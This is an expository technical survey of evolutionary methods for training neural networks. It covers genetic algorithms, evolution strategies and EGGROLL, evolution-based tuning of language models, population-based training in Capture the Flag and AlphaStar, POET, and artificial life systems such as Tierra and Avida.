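A genetic algorithm repeatedly scores, selects and mutates a population of separate networks. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a very simple version that does not mix the weights of two parents. To fill a new generation, the program repeatedly picks a parent at random from the highest-scoring networks, copies it and adds a small random number to each weight. It fills the last place with an unchanged copy of the old generation's best network, so the population cannot lose its best solution. Because luck affects the scores, the program replays each of the ten best networks 30 times before choosing the best.

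Evolution strategies, in the form now usual, keep one central network instead. In each generation, the program tests many slightly altered copies of it, then moves the central network in the direction of the changes that scored well. No altered copy survives. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, update the weights by this rule:

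θ_new = θ + α × (1 / (P × σ)) × Σ Fᵢ × εᵢ

Here θ is the list of weights and P is the number of altered copies. Each εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, and σ sets the size of the changes. Fᵢ is the score of the copy with weights θ + σεᵢ. The step size α sets how far the central network moves. The rule multiplies each random change by its copy's score and averages the results.

Suppose a simulated walker has only two weights, a and b, and covers 10 − (a − 3)² − (b − 1)² metres. The experimenter doesn't know this formula and sees only the distances. The walker starts at a = 1 and b = 2, where it covers 5 metres. With σ = 0.1, the program tests two random changes and their mirror images:

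| Change ε | Weights tested | Distance F | F × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (1.1, 2.05) | 5.29 | (5.29, 2.64) |
| (−1, −0.5) | (0.9, 1.95) | 4.69 | (−4.69, −2.34) |
| (0.5, −1) | (1.05, 1.9) | 5.39 | (2.69, −5.39) |
| (−0.5, 1) | (0.95, 2.1) | 4.59 | (−2.29, 4.59) |

The last column adds up to (1.00, −0.50). Dividing by P = 4 and by σ = 0.1 gives (2.5, −1.25), so with α = 0.1 the weights move to a = 1.25 and b = 1.875. The walker now covers 6.17 metres, further than any of the four that the program tested. A genetic algorithm that kept only the best of those four would continue from one that covers 5.39 metres.

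The average points towards higher scores because each helpful change counts for more than the equal and opposite harmful one. With enough random changes, it approaches the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the score averaged over all changes of that size. This works even if the score itself jumps, as it does when a walker either falls or stays up. Such and colleagues therefore class evolution strategies as a gradient method and only the genetic algorithm as gradient-free.

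### Games and walking in 2017

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained a simulated humanoid to walk in MuJoCo. This took 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, about as long as with reinforcement learning. It took 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total.

They also trained networks on 51 Atari games for a billion frames each. At 60 frames per second, a billion frames is 193 days of play, and each run took about an hour on 720 processors. The combined speed-up A was therefore about 4,600. If each processor ran one game at a time, S was only about 6.

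They compared the results with A3C, a reinforcement learning method that had trained for a day on 320 million frames. The two runs needed about the same amount of computation, because evolution strategies skip the backward pass that calculates gradients. Evolution strategies scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. On robot tasks, evolution strategies needed between 0.3 times (for a swimmer) and 7.9 times (for a two-legged walker) as much simulated experience as TRPO, another gradient method, to match its performance.

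Salimans and colleagues argue that evolution strategies have an advantage over policy-gradient methods when episodes are long. A policy-gradient method explores by adding randomness to every action, so the noise in its estimate grows with the number of actions. Evolution strategies make one random change to the network per episode, so this noise does not grow with the episode's length.

Such and colleagues tested their genetic algorithm on 13 of the games, using a population of 1,000 networks, each with more than four million weights. Each run used a billion frames, enough for 348 to 1,834 generations, and took four hours on a powerful desktop computer or one hour on 720 cores. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, took 7 to 10 days, although it trained on only a fifth as many frames. A3C had the best score on four games, and DQN, evolution strategies and the genetic algorithm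 each had the best score on three. On humanoid walking, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as evolution strategies and did slightly worse.

This success came partly from some of the games being easy. As a check, the researchers generated networks at random and kept the best. This random search beat DQN on three games, evolution strategies on three and A3C on six. In Frostbite, where the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo, it took under an hour to find a network that scored 3,620 points, compared with an average of 797 for DQN.

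In one maze, the reward rose as a robot's straight-line distance to the goal shrank, which led robots into a dead end. The genetic algorithm stayed stuck there, and evolution strategies and two reinforcement learning methods also failed. The same genetic algorithm reached the goal when it ignored the reward and selected robots that ended up where few others had been. In this approach, called novelty search, the experimenter must decide which differences in behaviour count.

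These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. Such and colleagues chose not to test against improved versions of DQN that already existed in 2017. Since then, simulators have moved to graphics processors, the largest networks in experiments of this kind have grown about 3,500-fold, and researchers have begun using evolution strategies to tune language models.

### Exchanging scores instead of gradients

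The ten-minute humanoid run was possible because evolution strategies need very little communication. In gradient-based training on many machines, each machine sends the others a gradient, which has one number for every weight. Salimans and colleagues instead gave all machines the same random seeds. A program generates the same series of random-looking numbers each time it starts from a given seed, so each machine could rebuild every change that the others tested. The machines exchanged only their scores, and each then calculated the same update.

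Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) shortened the messages further in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. For each pair of mirrored changes, they record only which change scored higher, or that the two tied, and pack five such results into one byte. The results of 1,048,576 tests then fit into about 105 kilobytes, however large the network is. By comparison, a gradient for a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

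These small messages can carry up to about 830,000 bits, far more than the 20 bits from picking one winner among a million variants.

Seeds also save storage in genetic algorithms. An evolved network consists of its starting weights plus a series of mutations, so the seeds that generated them are enough to rebuild it. Such and colleagues stored their networks this way in a few thousand bytes, 8,000 to 50,000 times less than the weights take up.

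Rebuilding the changes takes only a small fraction of the total time, even with 1,440 cores. Salimans and colleagues calculate that capping episodes at twice the average length limits the wait for the longest one and keeps the processors busy at least half the time.

The drawback of using only scores is noise. Each test measures how the score changes along one random direction in a space with one dimension per network weight. Only a small part of that direction raises the score, and that part shrinks as the number of weights grows. Averaging over many tests cancels the rest, but slowly. For general problems, theory predicts that the number of updates needed grows in proportion to the number of weights.

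Salimans and colleagues reply that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the size of the network. If a simple model receives every input twice, with a separate weight for each copy, it has twice as many weights, but the problem is no harder once the step size and noise are adjusted to match. In their Atari tests, the larger of two networks did slightly better.

### EGGROLL

Giving every variant of a large network its own weights also slows down the graphics processor. In November 2025, Sarkar and colleagues published EGGROLL (Evolution Guided General Optimisation via Low-rank Learning), a method that largely avoids this slowdown.

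Most of a network's weights form large tables of numbers, called matrices. An ordinary random change to a matrix with m rows and n columns needs m × n random numbers. EGGROLL instead draws two thin matrices, A with m rows and r columns and B with n rows and r columns, and multiplies them:

E = (1/√r) × A × Bᵀ

The rank of the change, r, is often 1. Each variant needs only r × (m + n) random numbers. When r is 1, a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 needs 16,384 numbers instead of 67 million.

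The change also never has to exist as a full matrix. To apply the altered weights W + σE to an input x, the program calculates

(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r) × A(Bᵀx)

The larger part of the computation, Wx, uses the same weights for every variant, so the processor can handle the whole population in one large multiplication. The second part is small and differs for each variant.

The saving comes mostly from moving less data. To avoid waiting for memory, an Nvidia H100 must perform about 300 operations for every byte it reads. It reaches that level with 324 inputs when they all share one matrix of this size. When every variant has its own full matrix, it performs less than one operation per byte, no matter how large the population is. With EGGROLL, it reaches 300 operations per byte with 352 variants.

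In a speed test, EGGROLL achieved 91 per cent of the throughput of plain inference, which means running the network without training. Sarkar and colleagues report that this is more than a hundred times the speed of ordinary evolution strategies. The test used a single layer and random numbers generated in advance, so the result is close to a best case.

Although each change has a low rank, their average does not. A thousand rank-one changes can add up to an update of rank 1,000, and the populations in all the main experiments were large enough not to limit the update's rank.

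Sarkar and colleagues trained small networks from scratch in 16 simulated reinforcement learning environments, including robots, puzzles and a survival game. EGGROLL did better than ordinary evolution strategies in seven, about as well in seven and worse in two, and was often much faster. In a separate test with several cooperating agents, it trained up to 2.4 times as fast.

They also trained a small language model from scratch. Its weights were whole numbers between −127 and 127, and it had no activation functions, the curved functions that let ordinary networks represent more than straight-line relationships. Rounding and clipping its numbers let it represent these relationships instead. Such a network is hard to train with gradient methods, but evolution strategies can train it using only its scores.

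The populations ranged from 2 to 1,048,576, and the largest, which still ran on a single GPU, reached a test error of 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better). A transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained with gradients on the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58, but it used plain gradient descent instead of the more advanced optimisers usual for language models. The experiment shows that evolution can train a language model from scratch, although the evolved model took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer.

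### Bias and sampling cost

EGGROLL works even though a rank-one matrix is a very restricted kind of change. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) calculates how much EGGROLL loses from this restriction.

One drawback of EGGROLL is that its updates are biased. Even with an infinite population, the average update generally differs from the gradient of the smoothed score. The two agree if the score is a quadratic function of the weights, as in the walker example. Otherwise, the leading error from low rank is proportional to σ²/r, so a smaller σ or a higher rank r reduces it. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a score for a two-by-two weight matrix where rank-one updates push the weights away from the best point, while rank-two updates move them towards it. That example uses σ = 1, whereas their runs on reasoning tasks used 0.001.

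The other cost is extra noise. For K random directions, each tested with its mirror image, and a score that is roughly linear nearby, the expected squared error of the update, relative to the squared length of the gradient, is

(mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r) / K

The term mn + 1 also appears with full-rank changes. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it is 16.8 million, and using rank one adds only 0.098 per cent. Low rank therefore adds very little to the noise that all evolution strategies share, which is already large. With 1,000 directions, the error is about 130 times as long as the gradient.

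In tests on language models, changes of rank eight brought no reproducible gain over changes of rank one, and each update took 12 to 25 per cent longer. The size of the changes, σ, mattered far more, and raising it from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70 to 100 per cent.

### Tuning language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that a population of 30 was enough for evolution strategies to work on models with billions of weights, even though errors this large should make them fail. They changed all the weights of seven language models, which had from 0.5 to 8 billion each. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to make a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

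They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods common for language models, giving each method the same number of scored answers. Evolution strategies outperformed both on every model, raising accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better version of GRPO. In most cases, evolution strategies needed less than a fifth of the answers to match the other methods. On the smallest model, evolution strategies reached 14.4 per cent accuracy, while reinforcement learning stayed at or below 0.5 per cent.

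In another test, the researchers rewarded short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless they were also penalised for drifting from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies did not do this, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because many slightly altered networks have to score well together, so a trick that works in only one of them counts for less.

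Later work found a smaller advantage for evolution strategies, and a side effect. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tuned a model with four billion weights using evolution strategies and GRPO, and adjusted the settings of both methods. On Countdown, evolution strategies reached 75.1 per cent after 100 updates and 78.6 after 300, while GRPO reached 74.5. They then trained the model on four tasks in a row, using 100 updates per task for evolution strategies. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution strategies but rose to 78.3 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, its score rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

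The weights moved about 90 to 100 times as far under evolution strategies as under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most directions barely affect the score, so nothing corrects the noise there, and it accumulates. With standardised scores, the distance after T updates should be about

√(α² × d × T / P)

for a network with d weights. With their values of α = 0.00075, P = 30 and d of about four billion, this gives 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, so by length nearly all of the movement was noise.

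This also explains how such a small population can work. Most of the huge error lies in directions that hardly affect the task, and the small useful part adds up over successive updates. Pretraining has also already put the model close to a solution. The loss of general knowledge suggests that the drift does some harm, though a larger population would reduce the drift.

### Comparison with gradient training

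Few studies match computation exactly, but several hold something close to it equal.

| Study and task | Equal for both | Evolution | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salimans and colleagues, 51 Atari games | Computation, roughly | Better on 23 | Better on 28 |
| Qiu and colleagues, Countdown, seven models | Number of answers scored | +36.4 points | +21.4 points |
| Sarkar and colleagues, Countdown, one model | GPU and time | 35% | 23% |
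| Sarkar and colleagues, new language model | Training data | 3.40 bits per byte | 3.58 bits per byte, with 1/180 of the GPU-hours |

In the third row, both methods tuned an RWKV model with 1.5 billion weights on one GPU. EGGROLL generated 1,024 answers at once, while GRPO generated only 64 because it needs memory for gradients. RWKV models use little memory per answer, so they suit large populations. On Qwen3, a more conventional model, EGGROLL raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 28.0 to 41.4 per cent, the same as a published reinforcement learning run with matching settings.

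The first three rows compare evolution with reinforcement learning, where evolution can compete because the gradients are themselves noisy estimates. When an agent gets one reward at the end of a long episode, it is hard to tell which of its actions earned it, so the gradient method has only a small advantage. Evolution falls far behind when a language model learns to predict text, because every word provides an exact error. One backward pass then gives the slope for all weights using about twice the compute of running the network forward, while evolution needs huge numbers of tests to estimate the same slopes.

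### Larger populations or more generations

Since more processors add individuals but not generations, it matters how far one can replace the other. The noise formula gives an answer for a simple case. Suppose the score has the same curvature c in all d directions, g is the gradient, and the program tests K directions with full-rank changes. A step of size η then raises the score on average by

η|g|² − ½cη²|g|² × (1 + (d + 1)/K)

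Noise makes long steps costly. With the best step size, each generation achieves this share of the progress that the exact gradient would allow:

K / (K + d + 1)

The table applies this to a problem with 1,000 dimensions that would take 500 steps with the exact gradient. A generation takes 1.4 real seconds, as in the earlier example of 20-second lives at the Genesis speed.

| Directions tested | Share of exact progress | Generations | Time |
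|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | about 50,600 | 20 hours |
| 100 | 9% | 5,500 | 2.1 hours |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 23 minutes |
| 10,000 | 91% | 550 | 13 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 500 | 12 minutes |

Increasing the population tenfold reduces the number of generations needed by nearly 90% when the population is no more than a few hundred sampled directions, but has almost no effect beyond about 10,000. In a real network, the point at which larger populations stop helping much depends on how many directions matter for the task. This is why 30 variants can be enough to tune a pretrained model, while training one from scratch benefits from a million.

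Even before that point, a larger population helps only if the experimenter uses it well. Kaya and Hashemi developed LOO-ROLL, a variant of EGGROLL that compares each network with the average of the others instead of with its mirror image, so each direction takes one test instead of two. When they used the saved tests to try twice as many directions, the squared error halved, but 13 of 14 comparisons showed no clear difference in results. When they used the saved time for more updates, a model with 14 billion weights completed 523 updates rather than 200 and solved 52.8 per cent of a set of mathematics problems rather than 44.7. They kept the step size the same in all runs, so those with more directions could not take the longer steps that a more accurate estimate allows.

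The tests can also limit the benefit of a larger population. When Sarkar and colleagues scored their language models on only four text sequences per update, a population of 1,048,576 did no better than one of 262,144.

Such and colleagues also compared their genetic algorithm with random search, which amounts to a single enormous generation. The random search used about as many frames as the genetic algorithm did over hundreds of generations. The genetic algorithm scored higher in all 13 games, significantly so in nine. When it ran for six times as many frames, its score rose in every game.

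Successive generations have this advantage because they can build on earlier improvements. Suppose a skill needs three changes, each of which occurs in one in 1,000 variants. If each change raises the score by itself, a population of 1,000 that keeps its best member finds all three in about five generations, or 5,000 tests. Finding them all at once would take about a billion tests. But if the first two changes do not raise the score until the third occurs, selection cannot preserve them, and extra generations lose most of their advantage. The search then needs a very large population or a different score, as in the maze.

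The experiments above needed few generations. Evolution strategies learned Pong in about 100 updates, and EGGROLL's Countdown run took 618. Each test was also short, so these running times do not apply to agents that must live for years before they get a score.

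## Experiments that combine evolution with learning

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved the bodies of virtual creatures as well as their controllers. The creatures had fixed behaviour, and he scored each one after about ten simulated seconds. Later researchers also evolved bodies, but they let each individual learn first and based selection on what it could do afterwards. Learning makes each life much longer, but a run may need far fewer generations.

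### Sims's virtual creatures

Each creature was a set of rectangular blocks connected by joints. Its genes formed a diagram in which each node described a type of block and each connection specified where to attach the next one. A connection could lead back to the same node, so one description of a leg could produce a row of legs. The nodes also contained small circuits of sensors, neurons and muscles, which the program copied along with the blocks. Mutations could change both the blocks and the circuits.

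Sims scored the creatures on swimming, walking, jumping or following a light. A population usually had 300 members, and the best fifth survived to produce the next generation. After 50 to 100 generations, some creatures paddled with flippers or wound through the water like snakes, while others hopped or crept like inchworms. Evolution also produced tall creatures that gained speed in the walking test simply by falling over, so Sims let every creature collapse before the test began.

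A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. The formula for T predicts almost the same time. Most simulations ran at nearly real-time speed, so S was about 1, and 300 creatures on 32 processors make ten batches:

T = 100 × (10 × 10/1) = 10,000 seconds, or 2 hours 47 minutes

With 300 worlds running at once at the Genesis speed of S = 14.3, the same tests would take 70 seconds.

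### Learning within a life

Sims's creatures inherited their controllers along with their bodies. If a mutation adds a leg, the old controller may not suit the new body. The creature then stumbles, and selection discards a body that could have done well with a different controller.

A two-level design reduces this problem. In the inner loop, each individual learns during its simulated life, usually by reinforcement learning. In the outer loop, an evolutionary algorithm compares the individuals after they have learned and varies what the experimenter has chosen to evolve, which may be the body, the settings of the learning method, the rewards, the opponents or the tasks.

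Learning makes each life (L) longer but can reduce the number of generations (G). When the whole population runs at once, T is about G × L/S, so learning saves time only if it reduces G by a larger factor than it raises L.

Take again a skill that needs three changes, each of which occurs in one in 1,000 variants, where the score doesn't rise until all three are present. A population of 1,000 without learning would need about a million generations to find the combination. Now suppose each agent can also try 1,000 random variations of its behaviour during its life. Its chance of completing the skill depends on how many of the changes it was born with:

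| Changes present at birth | Chance of finding the rest by learning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 63 in 100 |

These chances, weighted by how often each kind of agent is born, give a first success after about 170 generations. Each life is 1,000 times as long as it is without learning, but the run still takes about a sixth of the time. Learning also lets selection favor agents born with more of the changes, because those born with two now succeed far more often than those born with one.

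*Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021) reports a similar result for simulated robots that evolved for 30 generations. With learning, they took fewer generations to reach the final fitness of evolution alone. Each robot also needed time to learn, so fewer generations didn't necessarily mean a shorter run. The robots' gains from learning grew steadily over the generations, as the population shifted towards large bodies with a few long limbs.

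### DERL and the Baldwin effect

Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) describe a much larger experiment of this kind, Deep Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning (DERL), in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*. Each body had a round head and up to ten cylindrical limbs. Mutations added or removed limbs and changed their length, density and joints, but always kept the left and right sides symmetrical. There were about 10¹⁸ possible bodies.

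The researchers evolved bodies separately in three environments, with three runs in each. In the first, the agents had to cover as much flat ground as possible. The second added hills, steps and rubble, which changed in every episode. In the third, the agents also had to push a box across such terrain to a target.

Each run started with 576 random bodies. Each worker then repeatedly drew four bodies from the population, copied the fittest with a mutation, and trained the copy, which replaced the oldest body. Each copy started with random network weights and learned from 5 million actions. Its fitness was its average performance near the end of training. Workers started a new body as soon as they finished the last one.

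With 1,152 processor cores, 288 bodies could learn at once. A run trained 4,000 bodies over an average of ten generations in less than 16 hours, so each life took a little over an hour of real time. Each body learned in 32 copies of its world, with one network learning from all of them. If each action covered 0.02 simulated seconds, a life contained 28 hours of experience, or 52 minutes per copy, and S was about 0.75. Reinforcement learning can split a life between many copies, which is why the experiment finished so quickly even if each copy ran slower than real time.

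Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained them from scratch on eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope or moving a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing environment did better than those from flat ground on seven of the eight. The differences were larger when the agents had a fifth as much time to learn. Harder environments therefore produced bodies that were easier to control in general, although all the tasks involved moving around or pushing things.

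The bodies also evolved to learn faster. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that behaviour animals first have to learn can gradually become instinctive, which is now known as the Baldwin effect. Animals do not inherit what their parents learned, but learning takes time and energy, so those born needing to learn less have an advantage, and their genes spread over many generations.

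In DERL, the average time the best agents took to reach a set score halved within ten generations. One eighth-generation agent reached its first-generation ancestor's final score in a fifth of the time and went on to double it. Selection depended only on performance at the end of life, but Gupta and colleagues suggest that it indirectly favoured faster learning, because stable and energy-efficient bodies both learn faster and eventually perform better.

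Part of this effect follows from how the experimenters measured learning speed. A new body that performs twice as well at every stage of training will reach a fixed score sooner, even if it takes just as long to reach its own limit. The result also differs from Baldwin's original idea because the agents inherited no behaviour, only bodies that made the behaviour easier to learn. However, the reason doesn't matter for the length of a run. If the experimenters had stopped each life at the set score, later generations would have needed about half as much learning time as the first.

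### Population-based training in Capture the Flag

DERL discards everything an agent has learned when it dies, whereas population-based training passes learning on to other agents. An agent that is doing badly copies the network of a better one, then continues learning with slightly different settings. Biologists call the inheritance of learned traits Lamarckian, after an early theory of evolution that they no longer accept for animals. Such inheritance works well in software, where copying a trained network is easy.

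In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind used this method to train 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. The agents received only the pixels on their own screens and the points in the game, and the map changed from game to game.

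An agent can learn little from a win or loss after five minutes about which of its 4,500 actions helped. Each agent therefore also had internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or losing one to the other team. Reinforcement learning trained the network to collect these rewards, while evolution adjusted the rewards so that agents would win games. From time to time, the program compared two agents by their estimated chance of beating each other. If one was clearly weaker, it received copies of the other's network, rewards and settings. Each copied reward or setting then had a 5 per cent chance of changing, usually by 20 per cent up or down. At least 1,000 games had to pass before the agent could change again.

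Each agent played about 450,000 games, or 4.3 years of game time. With 1,920 four-player games running at once, the whole experiment would have taken about six days at real-time speed. The limit of one change per 1,000 games allowed each agent at most about 450 rounds of selection.

The resulting agents were stronger than experienced human players. Teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. After 12 hours of practice, two professional game testers still won only a quarter of their games against a pair of agents, although they found a strategy that won consistently on one fixed map. The agents' fast reactions explain only part of their success. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) also trained agents that saw everything about a quarter of a second late, and strong human players still won only 21 per cent of games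 against them.

To find out what each part of the method contributed, the researchers trained simpler versions of the agent. A version that played only against itself, with no reward except for winning, learned nothing. The other versions also took part in a test in which two copies of an agent collected flags without opponents:

| Version of the agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Plays against itself, with the game's standard points as rewards | 9 |
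| Population-based training, with standard points | 14 |
| Population-based training, with evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works on two time scales | 37 |

The increase from 14 to 23 flags most clearly shows what evolution added, because only the rewards changed. The increase from 9 to 14 also reflects more varied teammates and opponents. The largest increase, from 23 to 37, came from a network that people had designed.

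### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind next used populations of agents to train AlphaStar, its player for StarCraft II, a game in which players build armies and fight for control of a map. Strategies in the game can beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so an agent that plays only against its own latest version may keep changing its strategy without getting better overall.

The first version of AlphaStar trained in a league whose new members were copies of existing ones. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that training took 14 days and gave each agent up to 200 years of playing experience, a combined speed-up of up to about 5,200 times per agent. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professional players, each by 5–0.

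The final version, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, had 12 learning agents and trained for 44 days. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, tried to beat all opponents. Three "main exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the whole league. The program regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as additional opponents, creating almost 900 players in total.

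A main agent played half of its games against frozen opponents, most often those it found hardest to beat. If it has a chance p of beating an opponent, the program picks that opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − p)ᵏ

where k sets how strongly the program prefers hard opponents. With k = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90 per cent of the time.

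This league used less evolution than Capture the Flag because it did not replace weak agents with mutated copies of strong ones. Main agents were never replaced, and exploiters were periodically reset to a network trained on human games. Selection determined which opponents an agent faced, and all changes to its weights came from gradient updates.

The final agents reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players. Vinyals and colleagues measured the contribution of the training league in smaller experiments on one map. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 1,540 to 1,824, which corresponds to winning about 84 per cent of games against the weaker version. Human data mattered far more, as an agent trained without it was rated only 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used human games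 throughout its training. Before the league started, agents that had only learned to imitate human players could already beat 84 per cent of players.

Vinyals estimated in an interview with the games website Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar had played for roughly 200 years. Over 44 days, this is a combined speed-up of about 1,700. Each learning agent had 16,000 matches running at once, so S was only about 0.1. The training system's processing rate suggests a higher figure. The system processed 50,000 decisions per second for each agent, with an average of 0.37 seconds of play per decision, and used each piece of experience twice. These figures imply about 1,100 years of play and an S of about 0.6. On either estimate, the average match ran slower than real time.

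OpenAI Five, a system that played the team strategy game Dota 2, shows that a system can become a strong player without an evolving population. Its agents learned together from a vast amount of simulated play, using a scaled-up version of the reinforcement learning method PPO and human-designed rewards. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the system defeated a professional team and 99.4 per cent of online players. But the game was somewhat simplified, with fewer characters to choose from, and ordinary program code handled some decisions. The two games are also too different for a direct comparison of the methods.

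### Tasks that change with the agents

In the league, each agent's task becomes harder as its opponents improve. A program can also change the physical surroundings, as *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) did with the two-dimensional obstacle courses that a two-legged walker had to cross.

POET pairs every course with its own walker and repeats three steps:

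- **New courses.** If a walker does well enough on its course, the program may copy the course and mutate it, for example by making the obstacles harder.
- **Training.** Each walker improves on its own course. Wang and colleagues used evolution strategies for this step.
- **Transfer.** The program tries walkers on other courses, and if a newcomer does better than the current walker, it takes over.

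The third step can help a walker that is stuck. A gait that works on low steps may be a good starting point for a course with wide gaps, even if nobody would have planned that order. Wang and colleagues found that many of the resulting courses were too hard for a walker to learn by training on them directly, and that transfer was essential to the method's success. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021), which applied POET to evolving robot bodies, also describes the courses as stepping stones to gaits the walkers would not otherwise have found.

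When no small change improves an agent's score on a hard task, a series of easier tasks can provide intermediate steps and reduce the number of generations needed, as long as each task prepares the agent for the next. But POET also trains agents on many courses that don't contribute to a solution, so fewer generations on the successful path do not necessarily mean less total computation.

DeepMind applied the idea to a much wider range of tasks in XLand, a collection of computer-generated 3D worlds and multiplayer games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that learned by reinforcement learning, with each generation also learning from the best agent of the previous one. Unlike the bodies in DERL, a new generation therefore didn't have to learn everything from scratch. The agents coped with most of the tasks that the researchers had kept out of training,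 and failed completely on only a small share, which were impossible for humans too.

DeepMind (2021) called the process potentially open-ended, because the measure of success changed as the agents improved. It named two limits, the range of possible environments and the capacity of the networks. The first is serious because, although POET can produce endless obstacle courses and XLand an enormous number of games, both only vary the kinds of task their designers made possible. For example, an agent in POET will never need to speak, however long the run continues.

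### How much selection contributed

These experiments differ a good deal in what they left to evolution:

| System | Simulated experience per agent | Real time | What selection changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures | About 10 seconds | About 3 hours | Bodies and controllers |
| DERL | 5 million actions | Under 16 hours | Bodies |
| Capture the Flag | 4.3 years | About 6 days if S = 1 | Rewards and settings; which networks to copy |
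| AlphaStar, final version | Roughly 200 years or more | 44 days | Opponents |

In the last three experiments, gradients trained the networks, and selection made only a few decisions about how to train them. In DERL, for example, picking the best of four bodies supplies at most two bits of information, so selection supplies at most about 20 bits over a line of ten generations, while specifying one of 10¹⁸ bodies takes about 60. Learning set all of the thousands of weights in each controller.

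These few bits were still valuable. A gradient shows how to adjust a weight, but it can't easily show whether a robot should have another leg or whether an agent's reward should depend more on its flag. Testing such a change may require a complete training run. Selection is well suited to these decisions, and it produced both the better rewards in Capture the Flag and the faster learning in DERL.

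It is less clear that evolution was the most efficient way to get these benefits. DERL used 20 billion actions across 4,000 bodies. An engineer might instead design a good robot by hand and use all those actions to train its controller. Evolution would have the advantage if nobody knew what a good body looked like, or if one evolved body could be reused for many later tasks.

The hardware in these experiments is now out of date. DERL processed about 350,000 actions per second on 1,152 cores. At the 51,000 steps per second that Al-Hafez and colleagues averaged in their training run, repeating the DERL run on a single graphics card would take about four and a half days. The robots and learning methods differ, but the comparison suggests that an experiment that once needed a small computing cluster can now run on a desktop computer.

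Researchers continued to combine the two methods in 2025. *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* combines evolutionary search with policy gradients, and the EvoRL software by Zheng and colleagues includes population-based training as an option. Even with faster software, each individual must still learn before it can be evaluated for selection.

The time needed to simulate an agent's experience depends on whether that experience can be split up. AlphaStar's 200 years consisted of about ten million games of around ten minutes each, which could run in parallel because every game started afresh. A single 20-year childhood could not be divided like this, so better learning methods would shorten it only by reducing the number of years an agent needs.

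## Simulated ecologies with no set goal

Agents in an artificial ecology have no set task, unlike DERL's agents, which had to cover ground, and AlphaStar's, which had to win matches. They share one world, where they use energy, eat, reproduce if they have gathered enough energy, and die. Some researchers hope that such worlds will keep producing new abilities, as nature has, instead of stopping once a population has mastered a set task.

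### Selection without a score

Even a small advantage in reproduction can spread quickly. Suppose a mutation raises the number of offspring by 5 per cent in a population of 10,000. If it survives its first few generations, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.05 each time, and carriers make up half the population after about

ln(10,000) / ln(1.05) ≈ 190 generations

Most such mutations disappear long before that, because a lone carrier can easily die young. In standard models of population genetics, only about one in ten mutations with this advantage lasts.

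The value of a trait also depends on what other agents do. Attacking is useful when neighbours carry plenty of food, but avoiding others may work better once attackers are common. The pressures on a population can therefore change as it evolves, even without a program like POET that designs new tasks.

Agents that compete for the same food have to live in the same world, so an experimenter cannot spread them over thousands of independent copies. Their generations overlap, and the length of a run depends only on the number of steps and on r, the number of steps the world completes per real second:

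T = number of steps / r

### Tierra and Avida

The ecologist Thomas Ray built one of the first such worlds, Tierra, around 1990. Its organisms were short computer programs that competed for memory and processor time. The first was 80 instructions long and only copied itself. Copying errors produced variants, including parasites about half as long, which had lost their own copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Hosts that resisted the parasites then spread. Short programs copied themselves faster than long ones, so selection often favoured simpler organisms.

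Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processor time for useful calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how a complex ability evolves. Each population had 3,600 programs on a grid, and each newborn replaced a neighbour or its own parent. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 15 of them for copying itself and the rest blank. A run lasted 15,873 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction.

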